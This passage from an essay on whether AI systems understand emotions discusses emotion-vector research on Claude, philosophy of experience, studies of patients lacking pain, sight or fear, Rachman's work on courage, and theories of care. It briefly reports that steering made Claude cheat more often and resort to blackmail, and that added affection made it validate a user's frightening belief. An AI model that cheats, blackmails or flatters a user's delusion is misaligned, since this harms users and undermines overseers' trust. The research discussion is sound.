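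Each of these is the highest result from 30 or more layers, which makes the models look slightly better than they are. In one test of Gemma, the correlation fell almost to zero two layers after its peak. Arousal was harder to find, and the results depended on which model wrote the stories. The best correlations were above 0.4 with stories by Gemma and about 0.2 with stories by Apertus, compared with 0.66 for Claude.

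This is good evidence that models other than Claude have such an arrangement of emotions. But the arrangement is the least surprising part of the original study. Sofroniew and colleagues expected a simple model of word meanings to produce something similar, because people write about joy and delight in similar ways. The study's more important finding is that the vectors affect behaviour. Van der Ben and colleagues did no steering, so they couldn't test whether this is also true of the smaller models.

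### No lasting emotional state

Claude's emotion vectors mostly follow whichever emotion matters for the next few words, whereas a person who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. If Claude is writing a story about an angry sailor, the vectors follow the sailor's anger, and they may go back to reflecting the emotion in Claude's own replies when the story ends.

Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a more lasting state. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which a character felt one of 15 emotions but sometimes hid it or talked about something else. The classifier identified hidden emotions 76% of the time in new dialogues of the same kind, compared with about 7% by chance. It failed on ordinary documents, where the passages that activated it most contained little recognisable emotion, so it had probably learned quirks of the invented dialogues.

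They concluded that any lasting state takes a form their method could not detect. Claude may not need a lasting state to behave consistently. Like other current language models, it has an attention mechanism, which lets it use its internal results from earlier in the conversation each time it produces a word. It could recover the sadness of a message from ten minutes ago when that becomes relevant, without having stayed sad in between.

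### Goldenberg and Gross's objections

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue that none of this amounts to functional emotion. They say emotions have two main functions, interpreting situations flexibly and reorganising how the mind works in response. They don't require Claude to have a body or conscious feelings.

Goldenberg and Gross's first objection is that a consistent "fear" vector looks more like knowledge of the word's meaning than like fear. Brain-imaging studies have not found a distinctive pattern of activity for each human emotion, and the same emotion produces different patterns across people and occasions.

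Sofroniew and colleagues obtained each vector by averaging over 1,200 stories, so they would have ended up with one vector per emotion however much the stories varied. The vectors also work on new texts, which shows that instances of an emotion have something in common inside Claude, though they could still vary a great deal. Changing one number in a message about painkillers was enough to change Claude's interpretation of the situation, so its interpretations are not rigid either.

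Goldenberg and Gross conclude that the vectors are probably "abstract semantic representations of emotional concepts". Sofroniew and colleagues report finding something similar, and the dispute is mainly about whether the resulting behaviour should be called "functional emotion". A concept may be what a machine needs to understand other people. Recognising grief both in a man laughing at a funeral and in a woman carrying home nine jars of marmalade requires a concept of grief that covers both.

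The second objection is more serious. Fear narrows a person's attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last until the danger has passed. Goldenberg and Gross say that nothing similar happens in Claude, whose network performs the same sequence of operations whichever vector is active.

They are right about speed, at least for each word, because fear can't make Claude run through its layers any faster. Their claim about attention is less certain. Claude's activations help determine which earlier words it draws on, so an emotion vector could in principle narrow its focus. The steering experiments measured what Claude chose and wrote, so they don't settle whether this happens.

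The evidence on motivation favours Anthropic. Steering changed which activities Claude chose, how often it cheated and whether it resorted to blackmail. Goldenberg and Gross treat these changes as effects on output, like those of any other feature of the context. But psychologists also infer people's motivation largely from their choices, and a change across so many different choices is hard to distinguish from a change in motivation.

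The remaining issue is how long an emotion lasts. In the blackmail experiments, the researchers produced a lasting effect by adding the vector throughout. Without that intervention, Claude would have to reconstruct its state from the conversation at each word. Sofroniew and colleagues leave open whether this matters. Goldenberg and Gross have some reason to accept a state reconstructed this way, because they believe a group can be collectively afraid even though no single body contains the fear. If fear can be spread across a crowd, it could perhaps be spread across the words of a conversation. It would still need to have the effects Goldenberg and Gross describe, and the evidence for those is incomplete.

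The neuroscientist Nicole Rust takes a more favourable view in The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?*. People say a laptop has memory because it stores and retrieves information, without supposing that it reminisces, and Rust thinks "emotion" can have a similar functional sense. One of her examples is a programming session in which Claude had used up much of its computing allowance. The "desperate" vector became active, and Claude wrote that it needed to be efficient. Rust says the vector's activity prompted this response, but nobody steered Claude in that session, so the activity may only have accompanied it. The cheating experiments are better evidence for her view.

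### Which kinds of understanding the evidence supports

The evidence that models can do what is involved in understanding the woman with the marmalade is strongest for naming the emotion, one of the five abilities required. Models do this well in typical cases and less well when people hide what they feel. Claude can also keep track of whose emotion it is. Sofroniew and colleagues gave it sentences in which two people had different emotions. When a later word such as "her" referred to one of them, the representation of that person's emotion became active again in the later layers, while activity for the other person's emotion stayed low. Claude used much the same representations for users, for itself and for characters known only as Person 1 and Person 2.

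There is some evidence that language models can explain emotions. In another experiment, Claude received two versions of a message from a user who was throwing a big anniversary party with her partner the next day. One version said her marriage had been going "really good" lately, and the other said "really hard". The sentence about the party was identical in both, but the "happy" vector was much less active just before Claude replied to the version where the marriage was in trouble. So Claude's response to the party depended on something that would explain why the user might dread it. These studies didn't include the further questions that would test an explanation more fully.

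The evidence on prediction is thinner. One of Lv and colleagues' questions describes an 18-year-old who walks in as her brother's friends are laughing at a video of her, aged ten, performing a princess show in a bedsheet. The right answer is shame or embarrassment. The best English score on questions like this was 55%. These questions test whether a model can predict a feeling, but not whether it can predict what the person will do about it.

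Responding well to someone's emotions takes more than warmth. One user told Claude that her paintings predicted the future and that she was now afraid to paint disasters. Claude normally replied that she was probably noticing coincidences, and suggested that she talk to somebody about the anxiety. When the researchers added the "loving" vector, Claude called her painting "a profound gift" and encouraged her to paint sunrises after storms. The extra affection made the reply worse, because it supported a belief that was frightening her. When the researchers subtracted the vector, Claude rejected her belief more bluntly than it normally did.

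None of these studies shows that a model shares anyone's feelings. Sofroniew and colleagues chose eight user messages for which a fitting reply would have a different emotional tone, and compared the activation of emotion vectors at the end of each message with their activation just before Claude's reply. The two were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.11), and the "loving" vector rose every time, whatever the user felt. This difference is not evidence of poor understanding, since a good nurse can also respond to a patient's panic with calm affection. But affective empathy requires feeling, and the experiments were not designed to test whether Claude has feelings.

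## Whether understanding a feeling requires having felt it

A language model can name the grief of the woman with the marmalade and suggest why she took the jars home. Many people would still deny that it understands her, because it has never lost anyone. Set out in steps, their argument is:

1. To understand an emotion, one has to know what it is like.
2. The only way to know what an emotion is like is to have had it, or something close to it.
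3. Machines have never had an emotion or anything close to one.
4. Therefore machines do not understand emotions.

Currie (2026), in *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT*, takes a similar view. ChatGPT has neither the feelings nor the kind of body that go with emotion, Currie argues, so it cannot grasp what sadness is like. Emotion concepts may not even make sense to something that has never felt any emotion. (The chapter is mainly about whether people can empathise with ChatGPT, and it treats the reverse as an open empirical question.)

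The argument also applies to people. Suppose the woman goes to see Priya, a 26-year-old bereavement counsellor whose parents and grandparents are all alive. If "something close" means another bereavement, Priya doesn't understand her client's grief. If it can mean missing a friend who moved to Canada, perhaps she does, but then anyone making the argument has to say how different an experience can be and still count.

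### Mary's first tomato

The best-known support for the claim that only experience teaches what a feeling is like is a thought experiment about colour. In *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982), the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She has learned every physical fact about colour and how people see it from black-and-white books and television. Then she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato.

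Jackson thought it obvious that Mary learns at that moment what it is like to see red. He concluded that there are facts beyond the physical ones, though he later changed his mind. The argument about machines needs only the weaker claim that no amount of reading could have taught Mary what red looks like. A language model trained only on text resembles Mary in her room, except that it has read more and has no way to go out and see red.

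Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis replied that Mary gains abilities but learns no new fact. In *What Experience Teaches* (1988), Lewis listed the abilities to recognise red, remember it and imagine it. Someone who knows all the physics of cycling makes similar progress when they learn to ride a bicycle. Lewis thought experience was the best teacher of such abilities, but not the only conceivable one. If a surgeon could make the same changes to Mary's brain that seeing the tomato makes, she would know what red is like before she had seen it. On this view, people ordinarily need to have an experience to learn what it is like, but some possible minds might not.

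The philosopher Earl Conee objected that a Mary with no visual imagination would still know what red is like while she stared at the tomato, even if she couldn't picture it afterwards. That seems right, and it suggests that knowing what red is like involves more than being able to imagine it. But Lewis's account still helps make the dispute more specific. If a machine can't imagine grief, we can ask whether naming, predicting and explaining grief depend on that ability.

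L. A. Paul applied similar reasoning to large decisions in *Transformative Experience* (2014). A woman deciding whether to have her first child can read surveys of parents and talk to her friends. In Paul's view, she still cannot know what having this child will be like for her, so she can't decide by comparing what her life would be like with and without the child.

Paul may well be right about the prospective mother, but a midwife with no children can still tell a new mother's ordinary exhaustion from depression, explain why she burst into tears on the fourth day, and judge when to take the baby for an hour. If that counts as understanding the mother, much understanding is possible without the knowledge Paul describes.

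### Seeing why a feeling makes sense

The midwife's understanding may still be incomplete. In *Empathy and the Value of Humane Understanding*, Bailey (2022) argues that empathy is the only source of what she calls humane understanding, a direct grasp of how another person's emotion makes sense. By empathy she means imagining the other person's perspective in a way that is itself emotional.

Priya might know from her training that mourners often keep useless objects, and she could correctly infer that her client will keep the jars. Humane understanding would require her to imagine standing in that kitchen and feel some reluctance of her own to leave the jars behind. They would then seem to her, as they do to her client, like something one can't just throw out.

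Bailey describes humane understanding as a particular form of understanding, so there must be others. Her account therefore supports a narrower claim than the argument needs. A machine that felt nothing would by definition lack humane understanding, however well it could explain the jars, but its explanation could still be right and it could still understand the person in some other way.

The account also doesn't obviously require Priya to have lost anyone, since her imagination could build on other feelings. Currie, too, accepts that someone could empathise with a grieving person without ever having grieved. Philosophers can't settle by reasoning alone how far people can imagine a feeling they have never had, but researchers have tested what people who lack a particular feeling or sense understand about it.

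### People who have never felt pain

People with congenital insensitivity to pain have had abnormal pain fibres since birth. Nicolas Danziger and colleagues tested how such patients judge other people's pain in *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006). Neurocritic's *Misery and Empathy* (2006), a blog post about the study, explains that there were 12 patients, none of whom grimaced or pulled away from pinpricks, hard pressure or heat of 50°C. They took three tests alongside a larger group of people who could feel pain:

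- They read descriptions of events, such as a mosquito bite or having a tooth drilled without a painkiller, and rated how much each would hurt. Their ratings of other people's pain did not differ from those of the comparison group.
- They judged pain from people's faces, again much as the comparison group did.
- They watched video clips of accidents, including a gymnast falling off a bar and a boxer badly spraining an ankle, in which nobody's face or cries gave the pain away. They rated the pain significantly lower, disagreed more with one another, and were less upset.

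So the patients knew which events hurt and could recognise a person in pain. They had trouble only when they had to work out the pain from the accident itself. Someone who has sprained an ankle can probably draw on that memory when watching the boxer, but the patients had no such memory. Patients who scored higher for emotional empathy on a questionnaire tended to give higher ratings, so a general readiness to respond to others' feelings may have partly made up for the lack of memory. With only 12 patients, a small difference on the first two tests could have gone unnoticed.

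Danziger's team later scanned the brains of 13 patients and 13 other people while they watched injuries and pained faces. *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* (Jarrett, 2009) reports that two regions associated with pain, the insula and part of the cingulate cortex, became active in both groups. The team suggested that this activity reflected how upsetting the scenes were, which doesn't depend on having felt physical pain. The patients might have drawn on experiences of grief or being left out, which also involve these regions.

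People who do feel pain seem to rely more on their own pain when judging the pain of others. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* reports that when hypnosis dulled people's own pain, their brains also responded less to other people's pain. Observers may therefore reach the same judgement either through their own pain or through inference and other kinds of distress.

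### What blind people know about colour

John Locke thought that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. On this view, a blind person who had learned that marigolds are yellow might think yellow was their texture. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, found that people born blind know far more about colour than Locke supposed.

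*Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes a study of 20 blind and 19 sighted participants. Only half of the blind participants gave yellow as a common colour for bananas, compared with nearly all of the sighted ones. But both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to share a colour, and thought this less likely for two books. The two groups also made similar judgements about objects nobody had seen, such as green gems used for power on an imaginary island. When asked why objects like stop signs have the colours they do, about half of each group cited cultural convention, and a quarter cited the need to be visible.

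Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from early in life think red is heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do.

*Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes two limits to this kind of knowledge. In one earlier study, blind and sighted people agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. In another, most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruits and vegetables but didn't use colour when sorting them into groups. Evidently, people can know that a tomato is red without thinking of its colour when they sort vegetables.

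This is consistent with Jackson. The blind participants presumably don't know what red is like, and would learn it if they could see the tomato. But they understand why a stop sign is red and can reason about the colours of objects nobody has described to them, so Locke was wrong to think that without sight they would have only words.

### S.M. and fearful faces

The patient known as S.M. has a rare disease that destroyed her amygdala, a structure deep in the brain, on both sides. She had trouble recognising fear in faces but could recognise most other emotions. She also felt very little fear, so some philosophers took her case as evidence that people recognise an emotion by recreating it in themselves.

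In 2005 Ralph Adolphs and colleagues found a simpler explanation in *A mechanism for impaired fear recognition after amygdala damage*. They showed S.M. faces with only small patches visible and worked out which patches helped her. Unlike other people, she made little use of the eyes, which are the clearest sign of fear when they are wide, and eye tracking showed that she seldom looked at them. Her recognition of fear became normal when the researchers told her to look at the eyes, but got worse again once they stopped reminding her.

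The instruction changed only where S.M. looked. It did not restore her fear, so she could recognise a frightened face without feeling frightened at the time.

Justin Feinstein and colleagues tested her feelings directly in *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (2011). They took her to an exotic pet shop, where she held a snake and kept asking to touch more dangerous ones, and to a haunted house, where she startled an actor dressed as a monster by poking him in the head. She also watched frightening films without feeling afraid, but said other people would probably find them scary. She knew what normally causes fear, much as Danziger's patients knew that dental drilling hurts.

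But S.M. is weaker evidence than those patients, because she has felt fear. She remembered being frightened as a child, and that memory may be part of why she understands fear. In a later experiment, she and two other patients with similar damage inhaled air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which produces a feeling of suffocation. All three had panic attacks, compared with only 3 of 12 healthy volunteers.

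### Concepts learned only from text

Language models allow a more extreme test, since many have learned about the senses entirely from words. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 people born blind, 59 sighted people and a text-only version of GPT-4 to guess how many colours each of 60 objects has. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book, whose colours help to attract children, and an instruction manual, whose colours would be a distraction.

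The table gives correlations between the groups' answers, where 1 is perfect agreement about the order and 0 is none. Those in the last column are for how many more colours each group gave to one object in a pair than to the other. The two columns use different kinds of average, so figures are comparable only within a column.

| | All objects | Differences within pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups of sighted people | 0.72 | 0.86 |
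| Blind and sighted people | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4 and blind people | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 and sighted people | 0.50 | 0.23 |

GPT-4 had learned much of what people know, including that colours are more useful in a storybook than in a manual. Its answers within pairs were closer to blind people's than to sighted people's, though with only 30 pairs this could be chance.

One blind participant explained that a manual would need a single colour so that people could find it among other booklets. GPT-4's explanation was that "most I've seen" have a base colour, an accent colour and black text. It had seen no manuals and was presumably reproducing the way sighted people talk. For the same reason, a model's statement that it knows how grief feels is poor evidence that it does.

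*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) compared people's ratings of 4,442 words with those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both models' ratings of how positive or negative a word is had correlations above 0.90 with people's. For how much a word involves the feet and legs, the correlations were 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.58 for GPT-4. If missing experience were the main obstacle to understanding emotion, one might expect the models to do worst on emotional words instead. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 mostly on scales related to vision. Xu and colleagues suspected that training on images had helped, but OpenAI had published too little about the models for them to be sure. A later comparison, *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025), found that models with vision were no better than their text-only counterparts at distinguishing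 sensory contrasts.

These ratings are a fairly easy test of emotional understanding, because a model can learn that "funeral" is negative from the words that usually appear near it. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) set a harder test by asking 21 models to list whatever came to mind for abstract words. Given "art", a person might think of a painting, a favourite concert or a feeling of awe. The researchers sorted the answers into categories such as sensory and motor content, feelings and inner states, social content, and verbal associations. They then checked whether the models used each category for the same words as people did.

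The models' lists for abstract nouns mostly didn't match people's. On 293 nouns, the best model's average correlation with people was 0.37, while the estimated correlation between two groups of people was 0.97. For a second set of words, the figures were 0.33 and 0.91. Models listed fewer feelings and more verbal associations than people did, and larger models were not reliably closer to people. But when Chlapanis and colleagues asked the models to rate words for emotion, morality, colour and 11 other qualities, the best correlation rose to 0.76, compared with 0.89 for people.

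The models could thus use information about feelings when prompted but seldom did so otherwise, much as the blind participants could name a tomato's colour but didn't sort by it. Lack of experience alone may not explain the models' results, because they listed sensory and motor properties about as often as people did, despite having no more experience of touch or movement than of sadness. Their training as assistants may also lead them to answer such a request with definitions. The study therefore shows a difference in how models use emotion concepts, but not that missing feelings cause it.

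*Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026) comes closest to testing the ability that Lewis thought Mary lacked. Researchers told vision-language models to act as colour-blind viewers and arrange 15 coloured caps in order of hue. Each type of colour blindness produces characteristic mistakes on this test. The models could state some of the relevant facts, but one reproduced the red-blind pattern in only 2 of 20 attempts and another in only 7 of 20, usually giving the green-blind pattern instead. When the researchers recoloured the caps to match what each kind of viewer would see, and stopped telling the models to play a part, the models showed the right pattern in 54 to 59 of 60 attempts.

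In this case, the models could not work out how things look to someone else from their factual knowledge, but they could when given that person's view. This suggests that a model can describe an experience accurately and still fail to predict what someone having it will do. The result doesn't show a difference between machines and people, because most people with normal colour vision would probably struggle with the same task.

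### Lacking one feeling or lacking all of them

Danziger's patients could grieve. Blind people can touch and hear, as both Hauptman and colleagues and *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* point out, and S.M. feels anger and sadness. They could each use other experiences to understand the missing one, whereas a language model may have had no experience at all. The human cases refute the claim that understanding a feeling requires having had that same feeling, but not the weaker claim that it requires having felt *something*, because everybody in these studies had.

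Whether that weaker claim is true depends on what counts as understanding. Bailey defines humane understanding as requiring an emotional response, so something that cannot feel cannot have it. If understanding means naming and explaining emotions, language models count against the claim, since they do both quite well. A defender who says that the models only imitate understanding would need to name something that a person who understands grief can do and a model can't, or else accept that the dispute is about the feeling itself.

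Models can also draw on far more testimony than any blind person or pain patient. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3's training text would take a person 20,000 years to read. This may compensate for a lack of experience wherever people have written about a feeling often enough. The pain patients did worst when they saw an accident without any expression of pain, which suggests that testimony might not compensate when there is no sign of what the person felt. A behaviour predictor is often in much the same position, with a record of what happened to someone but no account of how it felt. A language model might have similar trouble with a situation that few people have described, though none of these studies tested that.

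The remaining premise is that machines have never had anything close to an emotion. Theories of emotion differ on this, and Anthropic's research on functional emotions doesn't settle it. But even a machine that did feel something might not feel anything close to grief. Its experience might be as little help as Priya's in understanding the woman's nine jars, or much less.

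## Courage

S.M. wasn't afraid of the snake she held in the pet shop, so she was not being brave. Whether an act is courageous depends on how the person sees the danger and why she faces it, and a film of the act may not show either.

### Aristotle's definition and its lookalikes

Aristotle, in *The Nicomachean Ethics*, described the courageous person as fearless in the face of a noble death, above all in war. "Fearless" is a little misleading, since he also wrote that such a person has given up hope of safety and dislikes the thought of dying. He thought that death pains good and happy people more than others, because they have a better life to lose. Courageous people stand firm because it is honourable, or because running would be shameful. Aristotle thought that someone who faces death only to escape poverty or an unhappy love affair is a coward, because he is running away from something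 else.

On this account, courage means facing something frightening for a worthwhile end, with a true view of the danger. Aristotle then listed five other things that people call courage. Any of them could keep a soldier at his post, just as courage could.

| Lookalike | Why the soldier stays | When he would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of disgrace or punishment | The law would punish him and his neighbours would reproach him | If nobody would find out |
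| Experience | He is well trained and well armed, and knows most alarms come to nothing | When the enemy is clearly stronger |
| Anger | Someone has hurt him and he wants revenge | When he calms down |
| Past success | He has always won, so he expects to win again | When he starts to lose |
| Ignorance | He doesn't know how dangerous it is | When he learns the truth |

Some entries in the last column come from Greek battles. Professional troops usually fought better than citizens, but Aristotle reported that at the temple of Hermes the professionals fled when the danger grew, while the citizens stayed and died. His example of ignorance was the Argives, who mistook Spartans for Sicyonians and fled when they realised their mistake.

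Aristotle didn't think all five were equally far from courage. The citizen-soldier's kind came closest, and anger seemed to him "to be courage if choice and motive be added". Adding these need not change how the soldier moves. As with Ruth's and Martin's Sunday visits, an observer can tell the motives apart only if circumstances change in the right way, and a soldier who dies in his first battle can't be observed in another.

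### Three people in a burning building

Suppose a kitchen catches fire on the second floor of a block of flats, and three people enter the building. Nadia, who lives across the road, has seen a child at a window and is terrified. Owen is a courier with a heavy box who thinks the alarm is a drill. Tess is a firefighter with breathing apparatus who knows the fire is small and shut behind a heavy door. All three wear watches that record their movements and heart rates.

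| | What the log shows | What an interview would add | What would stay uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | Second floor, four minutes, 158 beats a minute | She knew the stairs might burn and went for the child | Whether she would have gone without a crowd watching |
| Owen | Second floor, four minutes, 151 beats a minute | He had no idea there was a fire | Whether he would have gone if he had known |
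| Tess | Second floor, four minutes, 155 beats a minute | She had done this dozens of times and thought the risk was slight | What she would do if the floor began to give way |

Nadia's heart is racing partly from fear, but stairs and a heavy load can have the same effect. The courier firm's delivery list would explain why Owen was there, and the fire service's rota would explain why Tess was. That would leave Nadia as the only one without an ordinary reason to be there, but it wouldn't show why she went, and she might have gone back for her laptop.

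The interview helps most with Owen, who has no reason to pretend he knew about the fire. Nadia may not know how much the crowd influenced her. Tess's training does not rule out courage. If the floor begins to give way and she carries on towards the child, her experience no longer explains what she is doing.

### Bomb-disposal operators

The psychologist Stanley Rachman studied people who face danger for a living. His paper *Development of Courage in Military Personnel in Training and Performance in Combat* (1982) started from Peter Lang's theory that fear has three loosely connected parts: what people do, what they say they feel, and what happens in their bodies. Rachman defined courage as carrying on with a dangerous or stressful task despite feeling afraid, and called carrying on without fear "fearlessness".

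Rachman's definition differs from Aristotle's in two ways. A soldier who calmly accepts a noble death is courageous for Aristotle but only fearless for Rachman. Rachman's definition also doesn't require a worthwhile end, so a burglar who is afraid of heights counts as courageous when he climbs a drainpipe. Fear alone isn't enough on either account. *Courage Isn't Courage Without Fear* (2026), a preprint, likewise argues that in questionnaires, fear is a sign of courage only in someone who is willing to act.

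Rachman studied British soldiers who dealt with bombs in Northern Ireland, where 17 bomb-disposal operators died between 1969 and 1981. In one study, 20 soldiers kept weekly diaries during a 19-week tour. On average, each handled about 15 genuine devices and 22 hoaxes or false alarms. Seven reported no fear in any week. The other 13 reported significant fear at some stage, including four who reported a great deal. All 20 did their work satisfactorily, so their performance didn't show who had been afraid.

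In their final reports, 7 of the 13 frightened men said they had felt no fear at any stage, so asking them only afterwards would not have revealed it either. Asking beforehand may be more useful for prediction. *People who see themselves as more courageous do better in fear-inducing situations* (Reynolds, 2022) describes a study in which people's ratings of their own courage helped to predict their behaviour.

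The men's fear was also hard to infer from their circumstances. It had no simple connection with how many devices they handled, and several were more afraid of snipers on the way to a bomb than of the bomb. One man recorded very high fear while dealing with a hoax because he was sure it was a trap to get him shot. A system that measured danger by counting genuine bombs would have recorded no danger that day.

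Sixteen men also reported how they had come to terms with the danger, and could choose more than one answer. Most of the answers resemble something in Aristotle.

| Answer | Men | Closest match in Aristotle |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on training | 15 | Experience |
| Skill and confidence in analysing the job | 15 | Experience |
| Identifying with colleagues and the team | 15 | Partly the citizen-soldier |
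| Believing the job was important and the cause just | 7 | Courage itself |
| Fear of letting themselves down or showing anxiety | 7 | Fear of disgrace |
| Believing it couldn't happen to them | 2 | Past success |
| Pretending there was no danger | 0 | Ignorance |

At least six of the seven who cited a just cause must also have cited their training, so courage and its lookalikes can occur in the same man. There was also outside pressure. A suitable soldier who seemed unwilling to volunteer faced general disapproval and perhaps a transfer to a lower-paid branch, much like the reproaches and penalties that Aristotle thought kept citizen-soldiers in line. But the men's answers describe how they coped, which may differ from why they went.

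### What a heart monitor would detect

In a popular account of Rachman's work, Weizmann USA describes three groups of parachutists. Some jumped calmly, some were too frightened to jump, and some had the same bodily reactions as the frightened ones but jumped anyway. If people always fit clearly into one of these groups, researchers could identify the courageous ones with a heart monitor and an altimeter.

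Rachman's 1982 report covers 21 trainee parachutists. Nobody refused to jump, and the only one who didn't finish had injured his ankle. On a scale from 0 to 100, the five with the most health complaints rated their fear during their most dangerous jump at 51 on average, compared with 34 for the rest. Yet the two groups rated their own jumping about equally well. Trainees who reported more bodily reactions, such as sweating or a pounding heart, also tended to report more fear, but the correlation was modest (the report gives it as 0.46 in one place and 0.346 in another). All of this came from the trainees themselves. Nobody monitored their hearts or had an observer score their jumps.

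Rachman's team measured heart rates in a laboratory, where operators had to make difficult distinctions under threat of electric shock. The groups were tiny. *Fear/Anxiety and Sleep Deprivation Combine to Predict Courage* reports seven men with decorations for gallantry, seven without and seven civilians. In the harder half of the test, the decorated men had lower heart rates than the undecorated ones, although both groups described similar feelings. Measuring heart rates revealed a difference that questions missed, but it was a difference in calmness rather than courage. Rachman called the decorated men "strictly speaking the fearless actors".

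He later tried to use this difference to predict who would be courageous. *Second Year Report* (Rachman, 1990) describes his tests of 28 operators before they went to Northern Ireland. Their heart rates correlated only weakly with their reported anxiety (about 0.20 to 0.25), so either measure accounted for roughly 4% to 6% of the variation in the other. He labelled two men "probably courageous" because their heart rates and anxiety were both well below average, and put four men who were well above average on both measures in an "unlikely" group.

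Both calm men earned excellent reports from their superiors. In the "unlikely" group, two performed below average and one failed the final training course. The fourth, whom the method had classed as unlikely because he was afraid, also earned an excellent report. If he was as anxious in the field as in the laboratory, he may have been the most courageous of the six by Rachman's definition.

An army might still want the calm men, and with a larger sample the method might predict who will be good at bomb disposal. But it would be predicting skill under pressure rather than courage.

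Physical responses match reported feelings better in some conditions than in others. *Emotional Mental Imagery as Simulation of Reality* cites an experiment in which people recalled emotional events, and their reports matched changes in their heart rate and skin conductance in 41 of 53 cases. *Subjective and psychophysiological response to pictures of ancestral and modern threats* found a strong link between skin response and reported fear for heights, but not for venomous snakes. A sensor might therefore be a fairly good guide to whether someone on a roof is afraid, but it would not show whether they went up to rescue somebody or to win a bet.

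### Courage that a record misreads

Sensors can record a fire or a bomb, but some acts of courage are harder to detect. Suppose Paul has drunk heavily for ten years, and today he doesn't drink. He walks home the long way to avoid the pub and goes to bed at nine. His phone and bank records for the day look much like those of a neighbour who has never cared for beer.

Over several years, Paul's record may even count against him. If he has entered treatment four times and relapsed each time, his file contains four failures, while the file of a man who drinks as much but has never tried to stop contains none. A behaviour predictor trained on such files could rate Paul as less likely to recover than the other man. It may be right about his chances, but it would be treating attempts that took courage as signs of weakness.

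Records of disobedience can look the same even when the reasons differ. One soldier refuses to shoot prisoners, and another refuses to leave his trench because he is terrified. If the army charges both with disobedience and their files contain only the charge, a system trained on those files cannot distinguish the two refusals.

Suppose a nurse reports that her ward is falsifying its drug records. Her manager sacks her after eight months in the job, and she pays her rent late twice. A simple scoring system might add two points for a job that lasted less than a year, three for a dismissal and one for each late payment. She would score 7, while a colleague who saw the same records and kept quiet would score 0. The scores could forecast late rent quite accurately, but they would rank the two nurses the wrong way round on trustworthiness.

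In Rachman's diaries, a warrant officer who was often extremely frightened wrote that he had to resist the temptation to hurry and finish before a senior officer arrived. Eleven of the 16 men named working too quickly as a personal weakness. If he did resist hurrying, a log of completion times would show only that he was slow.

The nurse's act is in one respect easier to interpret than a soldier's charge. She would have been safer keeping quiet, so she probably didn't speak out of fear of punishment. But her act may still only have looked like courage. She may have been furious with her manager, or not have known that she could lose her job.

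This kind of courage is also hard to study. *An examination of courageous behavior in a laboratory setting* describes a courage test with both physical and social risks. The social items were problematic, and students who did well on the physical ones tended to like risk and strong sensations anyway.

### Judging courage in a story

A language model can recognise courage much better if somebody tells it what happened. Given the description of Nadia, Owen and Tess, a current model can pick out Nadia as the clearest case of courage and explain what is missing in the other two. Its training text includes war memoirs and much commentary on Aristotle. A model doesn't need to be brave to do this, since cowards can recognise courage too.

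But the description included the details that the watches missed, that Nadia was terrified and that Owen thought the alarm was a drill. Applying a distinction to a story is easier than finding out which story is true. The stories in the training text may also be slanted. If the seven operators who forgot their fear had written memoirs, a model trained on those memoirs would have learned that brave men feel less fear than they do.

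A fair test would have to stop a model from succeeding by word association. "Firefighter" and "burning building" often appear near "brave", so some versions of the story should swap the roles, with a courier who knows the danger and a firefighter who doesn't. The stories should be new, and people should answer the same questions for comparison. Follow-up questions could come from the last column of the table of lookalikes, such as whether the man would have stayed if nobody could see him or if he had started to lose.

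Some stories should also leave out the reason for the act. The right response would then be that nobody can tell yet, followed by a sensible question. A model that received only Nadia's log and wrote a confident tribute to her heroism would fail, even though she was brave.

The marking would be difficult, because Aristotle's definition requires a worthwhile end and people disagree about which ends are worthwhile. Two readers might agree that a deserter was afraid, knew he could face a firing squad, and left because he thought the war was wrong, but disagree about whether he was brave because they view the war differently. A test with a single correct answer would hide that disagreement, so the markers should record how people's answers divide and check whether the model can explain why.

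## Care

Ruth's father can no longer manage his mornings alone, so an agency sends a care worker, either Keith or Anita, to his flat at eight o'clock. The worker has half an hour to wash and dress him, give him breakfast and make sure he takes his tablets. Keith finishes everything on time. On her first visit, Anita notices Ruth's father pushing his toast around the plate. She asks why and learns that his dentures hurt. She makes him porridge and rings the dentist, which leaves no time to wash him.

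Both workers provide care for the man. Anita also pays attention to him, and Ruth, who is at work, cares about him more than either worker does. A machine might do only one of these three things.

### An attitude, a kind of attention and a job

In *The Importance of What We Care About* (1982), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt treated care as an attitude and argued that someone who cares about a thing stands to lose when it is damaged and to gain when it thrives. Unlike a desire, which can come and go in a moment, caring has to last. In *The Reasons of Love* (2004), he added that people who love someone want that person's good for its own sake and won't accept a substitute, just as a different, healthier father would not console Ruth.

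In *Caring* (1984), Nel Noddings described care as attention to a particular person. The carer tries to take in the other person's situation as he experiences it, which Noddings called engrossment, and then puts her energy into his needs instead of her own plans. Noddings thought this relation was incomplete until the other person had in some way received the care.

The political theorist Joan Tronto treated care as work. In *Moral Boundaries* (1993), building on earlier work with Berenice Fisher, she divided it into four phases:

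1. Somebody notices a need (the uneaten toast).
2. Somebody takes responsibility for it (Anita decides to ring the dentist).
3. Somebody does the work (the dentist adjusts the dentures).
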